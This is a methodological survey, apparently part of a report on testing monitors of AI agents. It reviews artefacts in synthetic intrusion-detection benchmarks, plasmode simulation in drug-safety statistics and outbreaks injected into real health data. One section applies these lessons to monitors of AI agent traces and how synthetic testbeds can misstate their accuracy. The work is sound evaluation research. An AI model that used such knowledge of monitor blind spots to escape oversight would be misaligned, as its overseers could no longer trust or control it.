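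McHugh (2000), in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, objected that nobody had shown that a detector would raise similar false alarms on Lincoln Laboratory's synthetic background traffic and on real traffic. McHugh argued that false alarms should come only from the background, so the evaluators needed to check this similarity directly. Lincoln Laboratory had published evidence that its emails had realistic word statistics, but this is weak evidence about false alarms.

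McHugh noted that real networks also carry "crud", legitimate but odd traffic such as malformed packets. Badly written software can send sudden floods of packets that look just like an attack. He found no sign that the evaluators had included such traffic.

The synthetic network also carried little traffic. On four training days that McHugh checked, it carried between 9 and 51 kilobits per second, while a university building with about 100 workstations averaged about 500. If false alarms rise in proportion to traffic, ten a day on the synthetic network would become roughly 100 to 570 in that building.

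McHugh did not test any detectors, so his critique left open how much these faults had affected the results.

### A detector that reads one byte

Mahoney and Chan (2003) began *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data* with a detector that they wrote "could not possibly work". It read one byte of the packet that opens each connection. During a training week without attacks, it recorded every value of that byte. During the test, it raised an alarm when a new value appeared, unless another new value had appeared within the past minute.

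The version that read the third byte of the sender's address caught 79 of 177 attacks (45%) with 43 false alarms. This result would have been competitive with the best systems in the original evaluation.

To find out why, Mahoney and Chan compared the simulated background with traffic to the main server of a university computer science department:

| Number of different values | Simulated traffic | Real traffic |
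|---|---|---|
| Addresses of outside computers opening connections | 29 | 24,924 |
| Time to live (a counter that limits how far a packet travels) | 9 | 177 |
| Window size (how much data the sender is ready to receive) | 7 | 523 |
| Browsers and other programs requesting web pages | 5 | 807 |

The real sample had about four times as many opening packets, but its size doesn't explain the gap. Half of the simulated addresses appeared in the first 0.1% of the traffic, and new ones were rare after that. In the real traffic, 53% of the addresses didn't appear until the second half. Running the simulation for longer would therefore have added few new addresses.

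In the simulation, an address that had not appeared in training was a strong sign of an attack, but a real public web server gets new visitors all the time. The attacks could also be recognised by their time-to-live value, which was often one lower than that of the background traffic. Mahoney and Chan believe the values differed because different machines generated the two kinds of traffic.

Some apparently sensible rules also worked only because the simulated harmless traffic was so uniform. Every harmless connection to a simulated mail server began with a standard greeting, and the only connections without one came from two types of attack. On the real server, 3% of the 12,911 mail requests lacked the greeting. A rule requiring it would have caught both types of attack in the simulation but raised hundreds of false alarms on the real server.

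### Mixing in real traffic

Mahoney and Chan thought it impractical to simulate internet traffic accurately, but considered most of the simulated attacks realistic. They therefore kept the attacks and added the university traffic to both the training and the test data, hour for hour. They shifted the real traffic's timestamps so that it seemed to arrive during the simulation.

They didn't need to remove the simulated background. If a property has r_S different values in the simulated traffic and r_R in the real traffic, the number in the mixture, r_M, satisfies

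max(r_S, r_R) ≤ r_M ≤ r_S + r_R.

The mixture therefore contains between 24,924 and 24,953 distinct outside addresses, almost the same number as the real traffic alone. Mixing in real traffic doesn't help with any property that the real traffic lacks. The university server had no connections using telnet, an old remote-login protocol, so adding its traffic couldn't make the simulated telnet sessions more varied.

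A detector might also learn to treat the real and simulated traffic separately, and then judge the attacks only against the simulated background. For example, all the real traffic went to one server, so a detector could identify it by its destination address. For SPADE, a publicly available detector, Mahoney and Chan replaced that address with one chosen at random from those of the four simulated targets. In other detectors, they removed or changed rules that depended only on simulated traffic.

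On the mixed data, the one-byte detector that had caught 79 attacks caught none. A version that read the time-to-live value went from 24 detections and 4 false alarms to 5 detections and 43 false alarms.

Mahoney and Chan then tested four serious detectors of their own. They counted a detection as legitimate if the unusual feature that triggered it had a plausible connection to the attack. For example, a forged sender address is a legitimate clue when the attack requires forgery, but an attack on a public web server can't legitimately be detected just because the sender's address is new. The table gives the number of attacks caught at 100 false alarms, with the number of legitimate detections in brackets.

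| Detector | Simulated background | With real traffic added |
|---|---|---|
| PHAD | 51 (31) | 23 (19) |
| ALAD | 47 (16) | 12 (10) |
| LERAD | 87 (49) | 30 (25) |
| NETAD | 128 (61) | 41 (27) |

Detections fell by about two thirds, from 313 to 106. Those without a plausible explanation, which were suspected artefacts, fell from 156, about half of the original total, to 25. Legitimate detections fell from 157 to 81. The varied background made them harder because more harmless events could now trigger alarms, while the limit stayed at 100 false alarms.

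Part of the drop comes from how Mahoney and Chan counted false alarms. The mixed data contained about 1.8 times as many opening packets, so a limit of 100 false alarms was stricter per connection. A comparison at the same false positive rate would probably have shown a smaller drop.

SPADE can run with or without the sender's address. At 200 false alarms, a version that used the address caught six attacks in the simulated data and one or two in the three mixed datasets. The default version, which ignored the address, caught eight before mixing and between seven and nine afterwards. Both versions caught few attacks, but the difference between them suggests that the sender's address was the artefact and that adding traffic did not simply weaken every detector.

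The experiment has other limits. Mahoney and Chan call their rules for legitimacy somewhat subjective, and all the real traffic came from one server. That traffic also contained attacks, including 33 suspicious web requests found by hand. A detector trained on it could learn to treat similar attacks as normal, and Mahoney and Chan note that cleaner data might have produced more detections.

### Newer datasets

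Later benchmark builders knew about these criticisms, but many still synthesised their harmless traffic. For an influential 2012 dataset, the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity generated normal traffic from statistical profiles on a test network with 21 Windows workstations, according to the survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025).

Layeghy, Gallagher and Portmann (2021), in *Benchmarking the Benchmark*, compared the harmless traffic in three synthetic datasets, published between 2015 and 2019, with traffic from an Australian internet provider and a university. They measured nine properties, such as the size and duration of connections. The two real networks resembled each other on most properties, and so did the three synthetic datasets, but the real traffic differed sharply from the synthetic traffic.

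To make sure that the real traffic was harmless, the team ran its own anomaly detectors, discussed anything unusual with the network administrators, and then selected 24 hours without anomalies from each network. This may have made the real traffic look tidier than usual, so the true gap could be larger. The team did not test how the gap affects false alarms. Still, the similarity between two very different organisations is an encouraging sign that real harmless data from one place could be used to test a detector for another.

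*Enhancing Trust in NIDS* (Flood, 2025), a thesis on network intrusion detection systems, found design faults in all seven of the newer datasets it examined. In one of them, UNSW-NB15, the protocol and the time-to-live value alone are enough to separate attacks from harmless traffic with 98% accuracy. The time-to-live value had also revealed attacks in the 1999 data.

In another dataset, every denial-of-service attack (an attempt to overwhelm a server) targeted the same web page. About 97% of these attacks therefore drew replies of almost the same total size, around 11,595 bytes, a size that never occurred in the harmless traffic. Flood trained a simple classifier on three features, including total size, and it matched the 99.7% accuracy of a published neural network that used 100 features. The problem was mainly that the attacks were too alike, so more varied harmless traffic might not have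 fixed it.

These faults can also change which method looks best. Flood repeated a published experiment on UNSW-NB15 in which a detector learns to recognise a new class of attack from 100 examples. The published method was 88.0% accurate, compared with 84.8% for a simpler one. After Flood removed traffic records that appeared in more than one attack class and features that were suspiciously predictive, the published method's accuracy fell to 83.5%, slightly below the simpler method's 84.4%.

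*Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that most widely used benchmarks still have flaws that undermine their results. It describes recordings of real traffic as more realistic but incompletely labelled, partly because of privacy concerns. More than two decades after the DARPA evaluations, researchers still often have to choose between realistic traffic and reliable labels.

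### How far the comparison applies to agent monitors

Medicine is a better guide than intrusion detection to a language model that is only prompted to act as a monitor. A blood test isn't trained on the people in a study, but its measured accuracy still depends on who they are. Likewise, a prompted monitor's measured accuracy depends on what the testbed contains, even if the monitor has had no earlier exposure to it.

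Mahoney and Chan's detectors, by contrast, learned what was normal from the synthetic background. A prompted language model would have no reason to flag an address just because it was the thirtieth to appear. The two-thirds drop in detections is therefore more relevant to monitors trained on synthetic traces, and may overstate the loss for prompted ones.

Agents also change faster than patients. The range of symptoms seen at a clinic may stay similar for years, but a new model can change how an agent plans, writes and makes mistakes as soon as a company installs it. Networks change at a rate somewhere in between. Layeghy and colleagues point out that KDD99, a popular benchmark derived from the 1998 DARPA data, predates YouTube and modern smartphones. An FPR measured on last year's agent may be out of date even if its harmless traces came from real users.

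The true label is often clearer in medicine too. A biopsy can usually settle whether a patient has cancer, but two companies can disagree about whether an agent had permission to cancel a job. Medical researchers could also estimate the effect of a design flaw from hundreds of studies, while even Claude Code's monitor has only a handful of published tests.

Agent traces are harder to combine than network traffic. Mahoney and Chan could merge two recordings by shifting timestamps because most connections to a server don't depend on each other. But in an agent session, each step depends on earlier results. Anyone who inserts a harmful action into a real trace has to make it fit the information the agent has already received, and may have to rewrite everything that follows.

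## Plasmode simulation: real records with a known truth added

Mahoney and Chan combined real background traffic with attacks whose times and targets they knew. Biologists and epidemiologists build test data on the same principle and call the result a plasmode. A plasmode keeps the structure of real data, but the researcher knows part of the truth in it because they added or set that part. Drug-safety researchers have used plasmodes for more than a decade to test their statistical methods, and statisticians have recently checked whether plasmodes are as realistic as users claim.

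### Known truth or realistic data

Suppose researchers use insurance claims to find out whether a painkiller causes stomach bleeding. The people who take it are older and sicker than those who don't, so more of them would bleed even if the drug were harmless. Epidemiologists call this confounding, and they have many methods for removing it. If two methods give different answers, researchers can't tell from the claims which is right, because nobody knows the drug's true effect.

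Researchers usually solve this with a parametric simulation, in which they choose a distribution for each variable, such as age or blood pressure, and a rule that links the variables to the outcome. A computer then uses these to generate random patients. The rule includes the drug's effect, so researchers can check each method's answer against it. But the patients are only as realistic as the distributions. With 100 variables there are 4,950 pairwise correlations to specify, and researchers often assume something simple, such as the same correlation for every pair. A method may then do well on the simulated patients and badly on real ones. Similarly, researchers know which synthetic agent traces contain misbehaviour, but a monitor that does well on those traces may do badly on real ones.

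A plasmode simulation keeps the real patients and replaces only the part whose truth the researcher needs to know.

### Two kinds of plasmode

Raymond Cattell and Joseph Jaspers introduced the word "plasmode" in 1967, in a publication on factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying factors behind many measurements. *Statistical plasmode simulations* (Schreck, Slynko and colleagues, 2024) quotes them as defining a plasmode as "a set of numerical values fitting a mathematico-theoretical model". The numbers could come from a real experiment that was certain to follow the model or from a calculation designed to fit it, so a wholly artificial dataset could qualify.

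In 2009, Vaughan and colleagues narrowed the meaning of "plasmode" to data that result from a real biological process, not merely a computer simulation, and whose makers know at least some aspect of the truth. Crossing mice of known ancestry can produce such data, because the animals' genomes are real and the breeder knows where they came from. Vaughan and colleagues used plasmodes to test methods that estimate what share of a genome comes from each founding population.

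Schreck and colleagues divide plasmodes into biological and statistical ones. The standard example of a biological plasmode is a spike-in experiment. Researchers take real samples from one population, assign them at random to two groups, and add a known amount of certain gene transcripts (RNA copies of active genes) to one group. A method that looks for differences between the groups should find only the added transcripts, since random assignment leaves no other systematic difference. The researchers can then count the method's misses and false alarms in data that have the natural variation of real tissue.

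Laboratory work is slow, expensive and sometimes unethical. A statistical plasmode uses existing records instead. A computer resamples the covariates (everything recorded about each patient except the outcome) and generates new outcomes using a rule set by the researcher, which Schreck and colleagues call the outcome-generating model. They call the process that produced the covariates the data-generating process, which the researcher does not have to describe because the covariates come from real records. Drug-safety researchers now commonly use "plasmode" in this statistical sense, as *A Methodological Review of Simulation Studies Published in Pharmacoepidemiology and Drug Safety* (2026) does.

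### The statistical procedure

The stomach-bleeding example shows how a statistical plasmode works. All the numbers in it are invented.

1. **Choose the source data.** The researcher needs real records that represent the population of interest, say 50,000 people who took either the painkiller or an alternative.
2. **Resample whole records.** The computer draws 30,000 people at random and copies each one's complete row, including age, illnesses and the drug they took. If it drew each column separately, the ages and the illnesses would each keep the right distribution, but some 20-year-olds would have the diagnoses of 80-year-olds.
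3. **Choose the outcome-generating model.** The researcher discards the real outcomes and picks a formula for new ones. Fitting the formula to the original data first makes age and illness affect bleeding roughly as they do in reality.
4. **Set the effect.** Suppose the formula is

   log-odds of bleeding = −4 + 0.05 × (age − 60) + 0.8 × ulcer + 0.405 × drug,

   where "ulcer" is 1 for people with a previous ulcer and "drug" is 1 for people who took the painkiller. The researcher has set the last coefficient to 0.405, which means that the drug multiplies the odds of bleeding by 1.5.
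5. **Generate the outcomes.** An 80-year-old with a previous ulcer who takes the drug has a 14.2% chance of bleeding. Without the drug the chance would be 10.0%. A random draw decides whether each person bleeds.
6. **Run the methods.** The researcher repeats the resampling and the draws to make perhaps 500 datasets, and applies every method to each.
7. **Compare the results with the truth.** A method whose estimates average 1.8 exaggerates the drug's effect. The researcher can also count how often a method's 95% confidence interval contains 1.5, which should be in about 95% of the datasets.

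Some methods estimate a quantity that isn't a coefficient in the formula, such as the average difference in risk across all patients. The researcher can still find the true value by generating outcomes for everyone twice, once as if they had all taken the drug and once as if none had.

In their preprint, Schreck, Slynko and colleagues (2023) gave an example using data from 1,098 women with breast cancer. The covariates were the activity levels of 5,000 genes, and the outcome was age at diagnosis. They set the effects by fitting the LASSO, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero, which left 232 genes with an effect and 4,768 with none. They then made 500 datasets of 711 records each and used them to compare two prediction methods. The results settled after about 300 datasets.

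They also compared the generated ages with the real ones, a check they recommend for every plasmode. The mean and the shape of the distribution were similar, but the generated ages covered a narrower range, even though the covariates were real. Schreck and colleagues could have widened the range by changing some effects by hand, but this would have altered the links between genes and age even further.

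### Franklin and colleagues' drug-safety simulation

Franklin, Schneeweiss and colleagues applied this procedure to insurance claims in *Plasmode simulation for the evaluation of pharmacoepidemiologic methods in complex healthcare databases* (2014). Some methods for removing confounding had performed well in small, simple studies, but nobody knew whether they would work in large claims databases. Ordinary simulations couldn't test this because they left out important features of claims data.

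According to Schreck and colleagues, Franklin and colleagues used data on 49,653 patients from a study of non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs, a class of painkillers that includes ibuprofen. They drew 30,000 patients with replacement, so the same person could appear more than once, and repeated this to make 500 datasets. They left each patient's covariates and drug unchanged. If doctors had given one drug mainly to sicker patients, the same was true in the plasmode, so the methods were tested against the confounding in the real records.

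The outcome was the time until a medical event, which is more complicated to generate than a yes or no. Some patients leave a database before any event occurs, for example because they change insurer. Statisticians say that such a patient's record is censored. Franklin and colleagues used two Cox models, one for the time to the event and one for the time to censoring. A Cox model has the form

h(t | x) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + … + β_p x_p),

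where h₀(t) is the baseline hazard (the event rate at time t for a reference patient), x₁ to x_p are the covariates and each β is the effect of one of them. In a simulation of this kind, the computer draws an event time and a censoring time for each patient and keeps the earlier one. The drug's effect is one of the βs in the event model, so its true value is known exactly. Franklin and colleagues also changed the baseline hazard to get the rate of events they wanted.

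The patients and their prescriptions are therefore real, but the link between a patient's history and the outcome is a formula. If two illnesses are dangerous only in combination, the plasmode will reflect this only if the researcher included the combination in the formula. The formula can use only recorded variables. A doctor might choose a drug because a patient looks frail, which a claims database may not record. Unrecorded frailty has no effect on the simulated outcome, so the simulation can't show whether a method copes with it.

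Researchers can get around this if they have richer records for some patients. *A Plasmode Simulation-Based Bias Analysis for Residual Confounding by Unmeasured Variables*, from the US Food and Drug Administration's Sentinel programme, describes 500 cohorts simulated from claims linked to electronic health records. The extra detail in the health records let the researchers study the bias from variables that normally go unmeasured.

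Franklin, Abdia and Wang turned the procedure into a software package, *Plasmode*, which can simulate the exposure as well as the outcome. A researcher can then decide how many patients receive a drug and how strongly their illnesses influence who receives it. This gives the researcher more control but makes the exposure data artificial too.

Setting the truth can also erase a real relationship. In *How Effective Are Machine Learning and Doubly Robust Estimators*, a study based on a US health survey, the researchers resampled people's covariates and obesity status without changing them, then set the effect of obesity on diabetes to zero. This is convenient because any effect a method finds must be an error. But obesity does raise the risk of diabetes, so the simulated population differs from the real one in the relationship under study. Schreck and colleagues list such nullified associations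 among the ways a plasmode can lose realism.

### Measurements that unfold over time

The basic procedure replaces only the final outcome, which isn't enough when an exposure changes over time and affects later measurements, as an agent's command affects the results the agent reads next.

Souli, Trudel and colleagues (2023) faced this problem in *Longitudinal plasmode algorithms to evaluate statistical methods in realistic scenarios*, which used data on work stress and blood pressure from 1,576 office workers in Québec. Stress was measured at the start and after about three and five years. Stress might lead a worker to exercise less, and less exercise might affect both blood pressure and later stress. To know the true effect of a whole history of stress, the researchers had to know the size of each of these effects, so they could not keep the real measurements from the later years.

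Let L_t be a worker's covariates at time t, A_t the stress at time t and Y the final blood pressure. The probability of a complete history over K time points is

f(A, L, Y) = f(Y | all A and L) × ∏ f(L_t | earlier A and L) × f(A_t | earlier A, and L up to t),

where the product runs from t = 1 to K. Each factor is the distribution of one measurement given those that came before it. Souli and colleagues fitted a model to the real data for each factor. The computer then resampled the workers' first set of covariates and generated everything else in order: first stress, then the next covariates, then the next stress, and finally blood pressure. To find the true effects, they ran the same models again with the stress history fixed. Three measurements of stress, each either high or low, give eight possible histories.

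Only the starting point of each simulated worker is real. Souli and colleagues consider this limitation unavoidable, because researchers can know the size of an effect that passes through later measurements only if they generate those measurements themselves.

They built one version with ordinary regression models and another with random forests, which average many decision trees and can capture irregular relationships. They used each version to generate 1,000 datasets of 1,000 workers and tested six statistical methods on them. The methods' 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect between 90% and 96% of the time in the regression version, and between 65% and 94% of the time in the random-forest version.

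The least biased method also differed between the two versions. In the regression version it was g-computation, which predicts each worker's blood pressure under each stress history. Its total bias was 0.56 mm Hg, compared with 0.77 for inverse probability weighting, which gives more weight to workers whose stress was unusual for their circumstances. In the random-forest version it was weighting, with a total bias of 1.79, compared with 2.02 for g-computation. Both versions started from the same real workers, so the difference came from the models that generated the later data. The regression version probably made the methods look better than they are, because most of them rely on similar regressions.

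### Duplicates and rare cases

A researcher also has to decide how to resample. An n-out-of-n bootstrap draws as many records as the source contains, with replacement. An m-out-of-n bootstrap draws fewer, also with replacement. Subsampling draws fewer without replacement, so no record can appear twice. A smoothed bootstrap draws with replacement and then adds a little random noise to each record. The researcher can also skip resampling and use the whole source every time, changing only the outcomes.

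Suppose a source has 1,000 records, three of which belong to patients with a rare disease. Simple probability gives the following results for a single dataset:

| Scheme | Records drawn | Distinct source records | Chance that no rare patient appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| n-out-of-n bootstrap | 1,000 | About 632 | 5% |
| Smoothed bootstrap | 1,000, with noise added | About 632 | 5% |
| m-out-of-n bootstrap | 100 | About 95 | 74% |
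| Subsampling | 100 | 100 | 73% |
| No resampling | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0% |

Duplicates reduce the effective sample size, as near-copies do in a testbed. If a researcher splits the data into training and test sets, copies of the same patient can also end up in both, which makes prediction look easier than it would be for new patients.

The smoothed bootstrap avoids exact copies, but the noisy versions still cluster around the same original records. Adding noise also works only for some kinds of data. A blood pressure of 130 can become 132, but there is no sensible way to add a little noise to a diagnosis or a line of text.

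Small resamples have fewer duplicates but often miss rare cases altogether. Across many datasets, the three patients with the rare disease appear with the right average frequency. In 500 datasets from the n-out-of-n bootstrap, they would appear about 1,500 times in total. This repetition makes the estimates for those three patients stable but adds no information about other people with the disease. Schreck and colleagues point out that the n-out-of-n bootstrap can also fail when researchers use it to estimate extreme values, such as those that determine a strict alarm threshold.

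Schreck and colleagues found no plasmode study that justified its resampling scheme or the size of its resamples. Four teams drew resamples of 30,000, 25,000, 10,000 and 1,000 records from the same 49,653 patients. Each of Franklin and colleagues' resamples of 30,000 would have contained about 22,500 different people.

These schemes also assume that the records are independent. If patients are clustered, for example by hospital, the researcher may need to resample whole clusters to preserve the similarities within them. The theory for resampling clusters is less developed.

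### A test on linear regression

Schreck and colleagues noted that hardly anyone had tested whether plasmodes are as realistic as they are reputed to be. Such a test needs a population whose properties are fully known, so Stolte and a team that included Schreck created artificial populations.

Stolte, Schreck and colleagues (2024), in *Simulation study to evaluate when Plasmode simulation is superior to parametric simulation*, used the linear model

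y = Xβ + ε,

where X contains the features (another word for covariates), β their effects and ε random noise. The standard method for estimating β is least squares. The team wanted to know how well each kind of simulation could predict the method's mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between an estimated effect and the true one. They set up 12 populations with between 2 and 100 features and approximated the true error in each from 25 million datasets.

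They then acted as researchers who didn't know the truth. For the parametric simulation, they had to guess how the features were distributed. For the plasmode simulation, they drew a sample from the true population and resampled it. Both kinds of simulation also needed assumptions about β and ε. Each simulation consisted of 1,000 datasets, and the team repeated it 100 times.

As expected, parametric simulation performed better when all its assumptions were right. The team then made the assumptions gradually less accurate until plasmode simulation performed better. The table shows where this happened for the correlation between features, whose true value was 0.20. Each generated dataset had 100 observations.

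| Plasmode scheme | 2 features | 10 features | 50 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsampling 100 from 1,000 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Drawing 100 from 1,000 with replacement | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| No resampling | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Smoothed bootstrap | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| n-out-of-n bootstrap | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.78 |

With ten features, subsampling 1,000 real records would already have worked better than guessing a correlation of 0.24. With 50 features, even a guess of 0.77 would have worked better than a plasmode using the n-out-of-n bootstrap. When 100 records are drawn from 100 with replacement, only about 63 are distinct, which is very few for estimating 50 effects and an intercept. This bootstrap overestimated the mean squared error by about 250% on average.

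Plasmode simulation clearly outperformed parametric simulation when the parametric assumptions were badly wrong. Every plasmode scheme in the comparison did better when the parametric simulation used a skewed or yes/no feature where the true one was normally distributed. Many schemes also did better when the true correlations came from real data, such as chemical measurements of wine, and the parametric simulation used the same correlation for every pair of features.

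Plasmode simulation has less of an advantage over a parametric simulation that estimates its parameters from data. When the team estimated the means and correlations from 1,000 records instead of guessing them, the errors from wrong guesses largely disappeared. Plasmode simulation that subsamples 100 records from 1,000 requires just as much data. However, means and correlations completely describe the normally distributed features in this test, but not most real records.

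A wrong outcome model affected both kinds of simulation. For given features, the variance of the least squares estimate is

Var(β̂ | X) = σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹,

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The true effects β don't appear in the formula, so wrong assumptions about them did no harm. But a researcher who assumed a σ of 0.4 instead of the true 0.3 would overestimate the error by 78%, even with perfectly realistic features.

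### A test on classifiers

The team's next study is closer to evaluating monitors because it concerns classifiers. Stolte, Schreck and colleagues (2025) asked how well a simulation could predict the performance of five common classifiers and rank them correctly. The performance measures included AUROC, sensitivity and specificity.

The artificial populations had 2, 10, 50 or 150 variables, including some that were skewed, some with two peaks and some with outliers. Every source dataset had only 100 observations. A logistic model generated the true classes. The task became harder with more variables, and the accuracy of one classifier, a support vector machine, fell from 94% with two variables to 71% with 150.

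The team counted a simulated result as acceptable if its error fell within the range that covered 95% of the errors from a parametric simulation with fully correct assumptions. Plasmode simulation was often acceptable with two variables but generally got worse as the number of variables grew. With 150 variables, the n-out-of-n bootstrap rarely gave an acceptable estimate of accuracy or AUROC. Stolte and colleagues therefore question whether plasmode simulation scales to data with many variables.

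Wrong assumptions about the variables harmed only the parametric simulation. With 50 variables, shifting or rescaling them made almost all of the parametric results unacceptable. Some of these changes were so extreme that every simulated case fell into the same class. Wrong correlations had little effect, often less than the plasmode's own errors. However, the true correlations were mostly near zero, and the team could not test large mistakes.

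To create wrong outcome models, the team multiplied the log-odds in the true model by 0.5, 2 or 0. Halving the log-odds turns a 90% probability into 75%, so the classes become harder to tell apart. Multiplying by 0 gives every outcome a 50% probability, so no classifier can be expected to exceed 50% accuracy. With two variables, the five classifiers' true accuracies were between 92% and 95%. With a multiplier of 0, the simulated results were almost always unacceptable, whether the variables were resampled or invented. Even with realistic covariates, a simulation can't measure performance realistically if the researcher has made the classes too easy or too hard to separate.

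How well the simulations ranked the classifiers was less predictable than how well they estimated each classifier's performance. With two variables, plasmode simulation often recovered the true ranking better than a parametric simulation with correct assumptions, but with more variables it usually did worse. A wrong assumption occasionally made the ranking more accurate. A simulation that correctly identifies the best classifier may therefore still give the wrong error rates.

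No resampling scheme was consistently best. Using the whole source without resampling often worked well, while subsampling 63% of it often worked badly, perhaps because the classifiers then had too little training data. The design may explain some of the inconsistency. For each combination of scheme, outcome model and number of variables, the team drew a single source dataset and used it for all 100 repetitions, so one unusual draw could affect the whole result. In the regression study, they drew a new source for every repetition.

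Both studies used small sources, which made the task harder than it was for Franklin and colleagues, who had almost 50,000 patients. The poor results with 150 variables may therefore not apply to large databases. But every source came from exactly the population that the simulation was supposed to represent. A researcher who uses records from one hospital to predict how a method will perform in another doesn't have this advantage, and neither study measured the resulting error.

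### What the source data cannot supply

Resampling can't produce a kind of patient who is missing from the source. If nobody over 90 took the drug, no plasmode dataset will contain such a person. Resampling also copies chance patterns. If two unrelated illnesses happened to occur together in the source, they will tend to occur together in every dataset drawn from it. This problem gets worse with more variables, because more pairs can be correlated by accident.

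The source data also limit which questions a researcher can ask. In *Causal Forests Versus Inverse Probability of Treatment Weighting*, Du, Johnston and colleagues (2025) tested how methods perform when the surgeon or hospital strongly influences a patient's treatment. They used both parametric and plasmode simulations, and set the treatment's true odds ratio to 1.5 in both. They could vary the number of hospitals from 10 to 500 in the parametric simulations, but the plasmode simulations came from 9,981 pancreatic surgery patients in 341 hospitals, and they could not change that structure.

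When the influence was strong, the average bias in the parametric simulations was 11.2% for causal forests (a machine-learning method) and 19.9% for weighting. Causal forests had a similar advantage in the plasmode simulations. The parametric simulations showed how the result depended on the number and size of hospitals, and the plasmode simulations made it less likely that the result was due to an unrealistic mix of patients. Stolte and colleagues also suggest combining parametric and plasmode simulations.

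The outcome model can bring back the simplification that the real records were meant to avoid. Researchers often choose a standard regression because its effects are easy to set and explain, but this can favour any tested method that makes the same assumptions. For example, if only a few variables affect the outcome, methods that search for a few important variables have an advantage. In 2008, *Evaluating Statistical Methods Using Plasmode Data Sets* called for clearer standards for generating plasmodes. Schreck and colleagues now recommend comparing the outcome model with the methods under test before generating any data. Researchers can also follow Souli and colleagues and generate the outcomes in more than one way, to check whether the same method still performs best.

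## Known signals injected into real health records

Public health departments watch daily counts of symptoms, such as the number of emergency patients with a cough, to spot outbreaks before a laboratory identifies the disease. Epidemiologists call this syndromic surveillance. It resembles monitoring AI agents because ordinary data are plentiful and the most worrying events, such as an anthrax release, have hardly ever happened. To test a detector, researchers add an artificial outbreak to the real counts, whereas a statistical plasmode replaces every outcome with a generated one. Drug-safety researchers similarly add known effects to patients' records. They also study drugs that should have no effect, to learn how often their methods raise false alarms.

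### Adding an outbreak to real counts

Mandl, Reis and Cassa (2004) set out the method in *Measuring Outbreak-Detection Performance By Using Controlled Feature Set Simulations*. They saw little need to simulate the background, because surveillance systems already collect plenty of real data. For the outbreak, they considered modelling an attack in detail, including the weather, the population and people's behaviour, but this takes a lot of work and depends on many assumptions. They preferred to describe an outbreak with a few settings that a tester can vary one at a time:

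- The size is the number of extra visits. It should range from near zero to at least twice the standard deviation of the detector's daily forecast errors. If a hospital has 140 visits a day and the standard deviation is 20, the tester would try 0 to 40 extra visits a day.
- The duration might be a few days for food poisoning or several weeks for influenza.
- The shape is the pattern of growth. A five-day outbreak might add 10 visits every day, or 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25, or 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32.
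- The start date determines which part of the real background the outbreak has to stand out from.

The tester inserts several outbreaks, far enough apart for the detector to recover from each one before the next, then removes them and inserts others on different dates. *Approaches to the evaluation of outbreak detection methods* (2006), a review of such tests, describes an experiment in which Reis and Mandl inserted 233 week-long outbreaks into real emergency-department data.

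To score a detector, the tester sets its threshold on the untouched counts, then adds the outbreaks and records how many the detector catches. Mandl and colleagues found that, at a fixed rate of about one false alarm a month, a detector that used a week of data was more than twice as sensitive as one that used a single day.

Results here also depend on whether the tester counts days or outbreaks. If a detector raises an alarm on three days of a five-day outbreak, the tester can record three hits and two misses, or one detected outbreak.

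The same outbreak can be easy or hard to spot, depending on the background. In *A software tool for creating simulated outbreaks to benchmark surveillance systems* (2005), Cassa, Iancu and colleagues added 56 visits to each of two real weeks at Children's Hospital Boston. The growth was visible on a graph in a July week with 120 visits but hard to see in a January week with 472. A later study of a pig virus, *Evaluation of the application of sequence data to the identification of outbreaks* (2023), therefore set the size of each artificial outbreak as a multiple of the background's standard deviation.

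### Six detectors compared in Seattle

Jackson, Baer and colleagues (2007) used the method on a large scale in *A simulation study comparing aberration detection algorithms for syndromic surveillance*. They took four series of daily counts from nine emergency departments around Seattle. The series averaged between 2 and 60 patients a day. They built 310 outbreaks of 5 to 50 extra patients, lasting 1 to 32 days, and added each outbreak to each series with a start date on every other day of 2004, producing 226,920 test datasets.

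Jackson and colleagues set each detector's threshold to average one alert per 100 days on the counts without injected signals. Earlier studies had mostly allowed one every 20 to 30 days, which the team thought would lead staff to ignore alerts.

The best detector, a regression model that predicted each day's count from the weekday, the month, holidays and the long-term trend, found 54% of the outbreaks. The other five found between 34% and 45%. They compared each day's count with an average of recent days and did not adjust for the day of the week. All four series had strong weekly patterns, which Jackson and colleagues suggest may explain the regression model's advantage. A simulated background without weekly patterns could have hidden that advantage, and the health department might then have chosen a worse detector.

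Even the regression model caught only 28% of outbreaks in the series that averaged 60 patients a day, compared with 85% in the series that averaged 2. In the series that averaged 35, it detected 35 extra patients on a single day 84% of the time, and 20 extra patients 46% of the time. A doctor would probably notice large, sudden surges without a detector, so averaging detection rates over all outbreak sizes can make a detector seem more useful than it is.

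Jackson and colleagues also measured time to detection, from the day of the first added patient to the first alert. In the two quieter series, the regression model tended to catch outbreaks within a day or two. Outbreaks that began with many cases generally took less time to detect than those that grew slowly. But the median time covers only the outbreaks a detector finds, so it needs to appear with the share of outbreaks detected. A detector that caught one outbreak in ten, always on the first day, would have a better median than one that caught all ten on the third day.

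The test counts any alert during an outbreak as a detection, even if the added patients didn't cause it, so some apparent detections were luck. A detector that raises an alert every 100 days on average has about a 27% chance of raising at least one during any 32-day period, if alerts are independent. Jackson and colleagues gave this as the reason sensitivity sometimes seemed to rise for the longest outbreaks. Running the detector on the same days without the outbreak would show which alerts the added patients had caused.

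### Invented patients in Dutch medical notes

Researchers still use injection and can now apply it to text. In *AI-driven early infectious disease detection in Dutch primary care*, Homburg, Danoe and colleagues (2025) built ERNIE, a system that flags unusual consultations in family doctors' notes and then groups similar ones. To test it on a disease that was new to the system, a doctor on the team wrote 30 consultations with symptoms of West Nile virus, and the team added them to real notes from February 2020.

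ERNIE flagged 29 of the 30 notes and put 27 of them in one cluster, along with six other consultations. The clustering is stronger evidence than the flagging, because the threshold for "unusual" was low enough that 10% of the training consultations exceeded it. However, one person wrote all 30 notes, so a shared writing style may have helped to group them. ERNIE also takes the month into account, and mosquito bites are rare in the Netherlands in February, so the same notes might have been harder to spot in August.

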